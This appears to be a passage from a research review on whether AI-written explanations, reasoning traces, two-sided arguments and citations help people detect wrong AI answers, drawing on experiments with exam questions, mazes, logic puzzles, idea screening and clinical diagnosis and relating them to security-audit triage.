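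A computer can do the searching instead. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues present PICK, a tool that takes several candidate expressions, finds cases where they disagree, and asks the user which cases to allow. In one problem, people had to choose the right pattern for words made of the letters a and b. 22% succeeded by reading the candidates, compared with 60% to 72% of those who used PICK. In another problem, none of the candidates was correct, and 26% of those who read them rejected them all, compared with 66% to 70% of those who used PICK.

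The tool also helped with access-control policies, which determine who may read or change what and are closer to security work. On a policy for accounting documents, accuracy rose from 40% to between 66% and 70%. Gains on the two other policies were smaller and mostly not significant. PICK must calculate where two expressions differ, which is possible for these restricted languages but not for programs in general.

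*Viverra* (2026) presents a tool that has a model write a program with assertions, runs a formal checker on the assertions, and turns only those that pass into comments. Crowdworkers answered eight of ten questions about the programs more accurately with these comments than without them. However, the comments stated the facts that the questions covered, so this test was easier than finding an error. The checker also covers only a limited number of loop repetitions, and the researchers warn that a partial list of verified facts may lead users to believe that the whole program is correct.

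## Answers shown with an argument for them, or with arguments on both sides

The programmers who judged assertions rarely looked for a counterexample unless they already had doubts. A model could raise such doubts by arguing both for and against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using exam questions that most participants could not solve. They compared two-sided arguments with one-sided arguments, reasoning traces and answers with no explanation. Half of the answers were wrong, so the results can show whether a written argument helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them more likely to accept an answer.

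### Judging answers that readers can't check

The questions came from a very competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight questions with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and judged whether each answer was correct. Half of the answers were. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

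The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw R1's full reasoning traces, and a third saw summaries of the traces instead, which is closer to what most AI companies show their users. For the remaining two groups, a different model wrote explanations afterwards. One of these groups got an argument that the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The other got reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect, with up to 250 words for each side.

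Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judges correct. Someone who judges five answers correct, two of which are wrong, has a false trust of 40%.

| | Judged correct | False trust | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.3% | 60.9% | .569 | .547 | 53.8% |
| One-sided argument | 66.0% | 43.9% | 56.2% | 75.0% | .643 | .592 | 58.3% |
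| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 57.9% | 76.0% | .658 | .589 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 55.4% | 64.6% | .596 | .570 | 56.2% |
| Both sides | 57.3% | 40.9% | 59.1% | 67.7% | .631 | .606 | 60.4% |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, so it is 100% minus false trust, apart from small discrepancies between the paper's tables. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and F0.5 is a version that gives precision more weight.

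Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in their table, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, a result they attribute to the participants' limited knowledge. False trust is also an awkward measure, because it falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept more wrong ones too. People shown the one-sided argument accepted more of both.

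### Persuasive, and perhaps informative as well

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". This can be tested with signal detection theory. Half of the answers were right, so the share of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from precision and recall. With a trace, people accepted 76% of the right answers, and these made up 57.9% of everything they accepted, so they accepted about 55% of the wrong answers (76 × 42.1 ÷ 57.9).

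| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| One-sided argument | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Both sides | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

(The paper also gives the acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by about a percentage point. By those figures, people accepted 54% of the wrong answers both with a trace and with the answer alone, but d′ still ranks the five groups in the same order.)

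The traces made people more willing to accept answers, as the lower c shows. But people with traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only about two points more of the wrong ones, which gave them the highest d′ of any group. Even people shown the one-sided argument told right answers from wrong ones better than people shown only the answer. If we take these figures at face value, the traces were both persuasive and informative.

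Two-sided arguments improved discrimination about as much as traces did, but left the threshold almost exactly where it was with the answer alone. They were the only format that clearly lowered the share of wrong answers people accepted. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with both two-sided arguments and traces. People who saw both sides accepted about eight fewer wrong answers in every hundred than people who saw traces, but also about eight fewer right ones. When the answer claims that code is safe, avoiding wrong acceptances probably matters more. In triage, dismissing eight more real vulnerabilities could easily be worse than passing on eight more false ones.

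These results all come from a small sample, with each group judging only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The group shown two-sided arguments accepted about seven fewer wrong answers than the group shown the bare answer. If every judgement were independent, that difference would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the 0.38 gap in d′ between the trace and the bare answer would have a margin of about 0.5. The true margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements. The paper reports no significance tests, and its results aren't enough to conclude confidently whether traces are informative.

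After each question, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a trace helpful and only 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were right more often in the second case (67%, against 56%). Traces may therefore have helped by making people more wary of an answer when the reasoning was confusing. Raw traces contain doubts and restarts (the published example includes "But wait" twice), and summaries leave most of these out. This might be why people did somewhat worse with summaries, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

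Familiarity with the question also seemed to matter. People who said they knew the answer immediately judged correctly 80% of the time when shown the answer alone and 62% when shown arguments on both sides, the lowest of the five groups. People who thought they could solve the problem with more time were right 47% of the time with the answer alone and 64% with both sides. These subgroups are smaller still, but an expert who already knows that a function is vulnerable could plausibly lose confidence after reading a fluent list of reasons why it might not be.

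### What the case against an answer contains

In the published example, R1 correctly answered a calculus question with π²/4 − 2. The case against this answer listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half, but R1 had made none of them. The most useful objection was that if a certain intermediate result were −1 instead of 1, the answer would be π²/4 + 2, which was another of the options. A reader who knows some calculus can check that intermediate result.

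An objection helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it tends to be more convincing when the answer is wrong. If a model can write an equally good objection to any answer, its objections will make readers more sceptical of every answer. In an audit, the objection "compiler protections might prevent exploitation" fits almost any memory bug. A reviewer can test a more specific objection, such as "an earlier function rejects images wider than 10,000 pixels, so this multiplication can't overflow", by looking for the check, then reject the finding if the check exists or take the finding more seriously if it doesn't.

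Palod and colleagues' two-sided format resembles the contrastive explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, and debate takes the idea further by having two models argue against each other. But Palod and colleagues' participants still started from the model's answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a more radical approach, called evaluative AI, which gives people evidence for and against each possibility without recommending any of them. This is meant to stop people from fixating on one option, but it takes more mental effort. Benk and Miller's slowest group worked in much this way.

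### Mazes, where a wrong path crosses a wall

Palod and colleagues chose people who could not verify the answers, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues used a task where people could, and varied how much work verifying took. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the error.

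In mazes 10 or 25 squares across, highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes 50 squares across, people who saw the path accepted wrong exits less often and chose the right exit more often. The researchers had also predicted a benefit in the 25-square mazes, which did not appear. The other results fit their account of the effort of checking, since a highlighted path saves little work in a small maze and a lot in a large one.

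The next experiment is more relevant to written justifications because participants got the same path as a list of words beside the maze ("left, up, right, up"). In both medium and large mazes, they overrelied more with this list than with the highlighted path. An exploratory analysis found no difference between the list and the suggestion alone. The list contained enough information to expose a wrong answer, but following it took so much effort that it apparently didn't help. A paragraph that describes how data passes through nine functions may also be too hard to follow to help reviewers, even if it includes every step.

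At the other extreme, one version turned the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. The group was very small, but the result indicates that people will reject a wrong suggestion when the error is obvious.

People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Incentives have limits, though, when people lack the knowledge to check an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people difficult questions and arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did. They were correct about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing mistakes made people follow the advice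 less and decline more often, but they still declined far less often than people without the AI. An auditor who can't confirm a finding needs to be willing to say so, and seeing an AI's answer may weaken that willingness even when no argument comes with it.

The maze experiments tested explanations under very favourable conditions, because every wrong answer came with a path that contained a visible violation. A language model's justification for a false finding can be coherent throughout, with no such error for a reviewer to spot. In a security audit, the closest equivalent to the highlighted path is a proof of concept.

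### Two kinds of difficulty

In another experiment, explanations seemed to help with easy decisions but not with hard ones, which looks like the reverse of the maze result. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple model suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the model's choice.

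The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. A biography scored 0 if everyone chose the same profession, and 1 if their answers were spread evenly over all five. For biographies near the easy end, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the highlights. The benefit disappeared as difficulty rose, and for the hardest biographies the highlights may have increased overreliance.

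Zhang and colleagues point out that large mazes and ambiguous biographies are hard in different ways. A large maze takes more work, but anyone who puts in the work will find one clear answer. An ambiguous biography takes about as much effort to read as a clear one, but more effort may not settle which of several professions is right. The explanations also differed, because a highlighted path is evidence that a person can test against the maze's walls, whereas highlighted words only show what influenced the model. Someone who sees that the model relied on "patients" can dismiss a silly suggestion, but learns little about whether the biography describes a physician or a surgeon.

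Security audits involve both kinds of difficulty. Tracing a value from a network packet to a memory copy is laborious but has a definite answer, so an explanation that marks the value's path in the code could save a lot of work. Deciding whether an odd sequence of options counts as a vulnerability is more like the ambiguous biographies, and curl's maintainers found that their disagreements with models were mostly about this kind of question. A justification may help much less with such questions.

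Zhang and colleagues analysed only the wrong suggestions, so their study can't show whether highlights made people better at spotting errors in easy cases or just more sceptical in general. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports results for both wrong and accurate predictions, from non-experts who checked a model's quality scores. With explanations, they overruled 79.1% of the wrong predictions, compared with 65.8% without, and followed 95.2% of the accurate ones, compared with 92.9%. Their d′, the signal detection measure of how well they distinguished wrong predictions from accurate ones, rose from about 1.9 to about 2.5, a clear gain on a task that people found fairly easy to judge.

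### Visual puzzles and law-school logic

The medium of an explanation may matter, as well as the difficulty of the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues ran two studies with visual puzzles and one with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. All the participants were university students in scientific and technical fields and earned money for each correct answer.

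In each visual puzzle, participants chose which of eight pictures completed a grid of shapes. In the first study, 27 students saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, which was either a text or a heatmap. The explanations made them more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy was 37.0% before any help, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence was 3.66 out of 5 before any help, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

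The second study gave 100 students ten puzzles each, split evenly over five conditions. The AI was right on six of the ten. Cohen and colleagues measured recovery, meaning that a student rejected a wrong answer from the AI and chose the right one. Students who read explanations written by a language model recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the probability it assigned to each option recovered from 37.5%.

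That is weaker evidence that explanations hide errors than it looks. The differences in recovery between the conditions were not quite significant (p = .055), and the explanations and probabilities came from different models, which made their mistakes on different puzzles. Recovery is also a demanding measure, because students without any AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. Many who realized that the AI was wrong would still have chosen another wrong picture. An earlier abstract by Cohen, Feng and Bloch said that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from AI errors". According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers revised the paper on August 18, 2026, removed the word "persuasion" and gave it a more cautious title.

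The logic questions produced a much clearer result. In this study, 80 students each answered ten questions, again with an AI that was right on six of them.

| Help with the logic questions | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer with expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
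| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations agreed with the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong, so the explanations did more than make them readier to accept its answers. They were also the only group to score above the AI's own 60%. This is probably the best evidence in any of these experiments that a model's written explanations can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, although the students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

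Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit logic questions better than puzzles made of shapes, because readers don't have to translate the words into pictures. Another possible reason is that the researchers asked the model to explain its best choice for the puzzles, but to write a sentence or two about each of the four options for the logic questions. Readers of the logic explanations could compare the options, much as Palod and colleagues' readers could weigh two sides. The studies also used different models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzle explanations and GPT-5 for the logic questions), so the results don't show which difference was responsible.

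The LSAT result is the more relevant one for auditors, because code is mostly text and whether a check covers every case is a question of logic. But the paragraph or two in an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a security finding may depend on a setting in another file that neither the code excerpt nor the justification mentions.

### Screening ideas for a prize

People triaging vulnerability reports usually work through a long queue and decide what deserves more attention. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied a real task of this kind: screening entries to a global health challenge run by MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. In total, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 entries. Some worked alone, some saw pass-or-fail recommendations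 from GPT-4, and some saw the same kind of recommendations with written reasons.

Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejecting an entry. They made better decisions than people working alone, whether they saw only the AI's recommendation or its written reasons as well. Adding the reasons increased agreement with the AI but did not improve decisions further. There were also signs that the reasons led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

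*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier draft of the same study, separates factual criteria from those that called for personal judgement. Written reasons made no significant difference on the factual criteria, but on matters of judgement, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. The 72 experts responded in much the same way as the 156 community screeners. In mouse-tracking data, evaluators who clicked more on the AI's factual objections were more likely to overrule them, particularly when they could read the reasons. Evaluators could check a factual objection against the application, but they had no similar way to test a well-written opinion.

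If this carries over to security, a justification might have little effect on whether a reviewer believes that a program crashes, but a much larger effect on whether the reviewer considers the crash serious. Seriousness is also the judgement that models most often got wrong at curl.

Nobody knows which of the rejected entries in the field experiment would have succeeded, however, so its measure of quality depends on other people's judgement. Accounts of the results also differ. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) cites a later version in which recommendations without reasons improved decisions compared with people working alone, but recommendations with reasons did not, and advises organisations to leave the reasons out when they screen ideas. *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a press report reposted by APH Networks, appears to describe the same experiment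 and adds that evaluators deferred more to the AI's wrong decisions when it explained them. In all the versions, the reasons made people comply more but did not improve their decisions.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A team could change when people see the explanation instead of changing the explanation itself. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the classic test of this. It borrows cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements.

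In one experiment, 199 online participants looked at photos of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions by estimating how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. Some participants saw this help immediately. Others had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. The rest had to either wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

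| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Help shown immediately | Commit, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. People must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, because they rejected some good advice along with the bad. Combining the averages in the table puts that drop at about five percentage points, from roughly 72% to 67%. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestions.

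The results give only limited support to the advice of Tufano and colleagues that code reviewers should submit their own comments before they see a model's. The researchers analysed committing first together with two other forcing designs, and found no significant differences among the three. The experiment also didn't vary whether an explanation was present, so it can't show whether committing first protects people from a persuasive argument. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than getting the AI's help immediately, and across the experiment, people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its triage tool by asking reviewers which version they preferred could easily end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

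## Clinicians given wrong advice with an explanation

Most participants in the experiments on exam questions, mazes and puzzles were students or members of the public. In medicine, researchers have given professionals AI advice with an explanation in their own field, and the advice was often deliberately wrong. The explanation in the older medical experiments was usually a highlighted image, while in several recent ones it is text from a language model.

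### Highlights that exposed a bad cue

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They judged two patients without help, as a baseline. For six others, an AI model scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100.

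Three of those six patients had scores from a reasonably accurate model. For the other three, the researchers used a model that was biased about one disease. BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the biases. One model always gave a high score for pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and another always gave a high score for heart failure to those with a body mass index of 30 or more. A third gave a high score for COPD whenever the researchers applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

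About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap on the X-ray whenever a score was above 50. The heatmap coloured the regions that had most influenced the model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that the biased models' heatmaps pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

| Accuracy (baseline 73.0%) | Scores alone | Scores with heatmaps |
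|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost when using the biased models. The margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the loss. The Hospitalist reports that the loss without heatmaps came mainly from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. The equivalent in an audit would be accepting false positives.

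Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. But a heatmap marks an area without explaining how the model used it. A clinician had to recognize that the bright area was bone and that bone is irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia, then conclude that the score was worthless. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, so many had little reason to suspect such bias.

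Even clinicians who worked all this out would have learned nothing about whether the patient had pneumonia, and would still have had to judge a case as hard as the ones they judged unaided. The heatmaps were fairly faithful to the model, but Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. Similarly, a security tool might reveal that it flagged a function because of the function's name. The reviewer could then discount the alert, but would still have to read the function.

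Highlights may not add much when the advice is good either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlights. The gain from adding highlights was not statistically significant.

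### A sentence of reasons

Written reasons can direct the reader to evidence about the patient, which the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment did not do. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested written reasons on 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. They earned more by putting more points on the right diagnosis.

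GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time. Some students saw a single recommended diagnosis, such as B, and others saw probabilities, such as 60% for B, 30% for A and 10% for C. In each format, some students also got reasons, for example that the patient had pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white blood cell count.

| Average probability given to the right diagnosis | Right advice, no reasons | Right advice, with reasons | Wrong advice, no reasons | Wrong advice, with reasons |
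|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat recommendation | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| Both formats together | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Overall, the reasons added 6.3 points when the advice was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. (The abstract gives 4.3 and 4.6, and the text gives 6.0 and 4.4. The direction is the same each time, but the exact sizes are doubtful.)

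When the AI was wrong and gave no reasons, students shown probabilities kept more of their belief in the right diagnosis than students given flat advice. Most of that advantage disappeared when reasons came with the probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation removes the doubt that the percentages express. The evidence for this is weak, since the 6.6-point drop with probabilities was significant only at the 10% level and the 3.1-point drop with flat advice was not significant at all. If they are right, a confident explanation could lead reviewers to overlook a security tool's "medium" confidence rating for a finding.

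The wrong advice itself did more harm than the reasons given for it. Before seeing the AI's wrong advice, students who favoured the right diagnosis gave it 79.9%. That fell to 35.7% after advice without reasons and to 21.3% after advice with them. Students who started out wrong and got right advice ended at 74.6% without reasons and 88.4% with them.

To find out whether the reasons made students more discerning, Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate each student must have taken the AI to be. If a student first gives the recommended diagnosis a probability p, and the AI is right with probability μ, the student should end up at

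pμ ÷ [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ) ÷ 4]

The 4 is there because the calculation spreads the AI's errors evenly over the other four diagnoses. If the AI is right 73% of the time, a student who starts with 20% on each diagnosis should therefore end at 73% on the one it recommends. A student who ends at 88% is treating the AI as if it were right 88% of the time.

Reasons raised the accuracy that students attributed to the AI from 83.9% to 88.2% when its advice was right, and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. Students attributed somewhat lower accuracy to wrong advice with or without reasons, and the reasons hardly changed the gap. The reasons mostly made students more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

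Average accuracy still rose by 3.3 points, because the AI was right in almost three quarters of cases. On these figures, the explanations would do more harm than good if losing a point to wrong advice mattered more than about three and a half times as much as gaining one from right advice. That could easily be the case when an AI wrongly assures a reviewer that code is safe.

### How much experience protects

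Students have little experience to weigh against an AI's recommendation. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, some of them very experienced. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next, and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

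| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The images in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show that the system displayed a category and a heatmap. It gave no written argument, so the experiment shows how strongly a suggestion can sway an expert without any prose. Fluent text plausibly makes the problem worse, and the results from Khanna's students suggest that it does, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

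*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found in an experiment that very experienced readers of brain scans were less swayed by false AI findings than inexperienced readers. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read them without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable with or without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

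*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, which included written explanations by language models. Lay people showed more automation bias with these explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Expertise seems to protect people, but Dratsch's very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. A senior auditor's experience may also offer only partial protection.

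### Wrong advice from language models

Teaching doctors about AI's weaknesses might also protect them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

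Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. For the leading diagnosis alone, they scored 90.5% and 76.1%. These averages appear to cover all six cases, so the drop on the three cases with errors in the advice was probably about twice as large. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of doctors in each group read it, according to NEJM Clinician.

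The trial shows that a language model's errors can mislead doctors who have learned to look for them. It had no group that saw the recommendations without their supporting text, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the model's arguments.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did vary the text, and report the result most favorable to explanations in this field. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in.

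| | Little or no reasoning | Five possible diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Cases where GPT-4's first choice was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Right diagnoses that radiologists followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

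(The ranges separate cases where the accompanying explanation was correct from cases where it was not.)

Only the group shown step-by-step reasoning did clearly better than radiologists working alone. It also beat the group shown little or no reasoning by 7.2 points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

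The last row of the table gives little support to that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with full reasoning as with almost none. They gained mainly by following more of the right diagnoses, and GPT-4 was also right on one more case when it reasoned step by step. On the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% without it, but the difference was not significant. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, favoured the reasoning.

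The radiologists also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step reasoning was faulty (94%) than when it was sound (91%). If they had been testing the reasoning, its mistakes should have made them more hesitant. Still, a text that leads experts to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones helps them tell the two apart, so this result is better than the one from Khanna's students.

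The list of five diagnoses did badly, while two-sided arguments had promising results in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Palod and colleagues gave readers reasons against the answer, whereas the radiologists got rival answers with a reason for each. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. An auditor who receives five possible causes of a crash might likewise overlook a sixth.

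### When a source seems to support the answer

A model can also cite sources for its answer, which a doctor can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw an answer from a system built on the model Llama 4 Scout, with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer, and could then change their own.

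The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. When they disagreed with the system, their response depended heavily on the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Corrected a wrong answer when the system was right | Abandoned a right answer when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the system's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
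| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The signal detection formula gives a d′ of about 0.3 for the first row and 1.0 for the second. Physicians who saw no support were cautious and fairly discerning, while those who saw support accepted most answers, right or wrong. The d′ values are rough because the wrong-answer figures come from only 48 decisions.

Relying on the citations was still reasonable. The system was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw support for its answer, and on 66% of the rest. Reviewers who trust a usually reliable sign will be right most of the time, but it will be hard to warn them when the sign is misleading.

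Chanda and colleagues did not randomize the citations, so the table can't show that the citations caused the changes. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have read the sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the answer and sources separately. An auditor could likewise read too much into a link to library documentation that accurately describes a dangerous function but doesn't show that an attacker can reach it in the program being audited.

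These physicians committed to an answer before they saw the system's, which is the order that Tufano and colleagues recommend for code review, but they still abandoned right answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which a language model gave either the first opinion or the second. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

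### Patients and programs

Doctors and security auditors both use expert judgement to decide whether a finding is there and what it means. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that when a language model gave breast imaging residents wrong risk estimates, they followed the model on what to do next in 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly. An auditor might likewise confirm what a bug does but accept a model's wrong urgency rating.

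Both kinds of expert also work under time pressure, which the experiments mostly left out. Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit. In an editorial on Jabbour's experiment, quoted by AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera and colleagues warn that time pressure in ordinary practice is likely to compound the errors. None of these experiments compared hurried with unhurried clinicians, but a security team with a long queue has good reason to expect time pressure to compound its errors too.

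Serious errors are rarer in practice than in most of these experiments, where the AI was wrong in between a fifth and a half of the cases. Anthropic's outside firms rejected about one candidate in seventeen. An auditor who seldom sees a wrong finding has fewer chances to learn to recognize one, and results averaged over all findings will hide the harm from the wrong ones. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted wrong AI advice and lost accuracy in only 0.2% of all observations. This suggests the overall risk in that trial was low, but it doesn't show how often pathologists resisted the AI when it was wrong, because the rate also counts observations where the AI was right.

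The biggest difference between security audits and these experiments is that an auditor can often test a claimed vulnerability by running code, while the clinicians had a fixed set of facts and could not order another test. Even in a hospital, more tests may leave the diagnosis uncertain. The clinical results therefore probably overstate the danger of persuasive text when a security finding comes with a working test.

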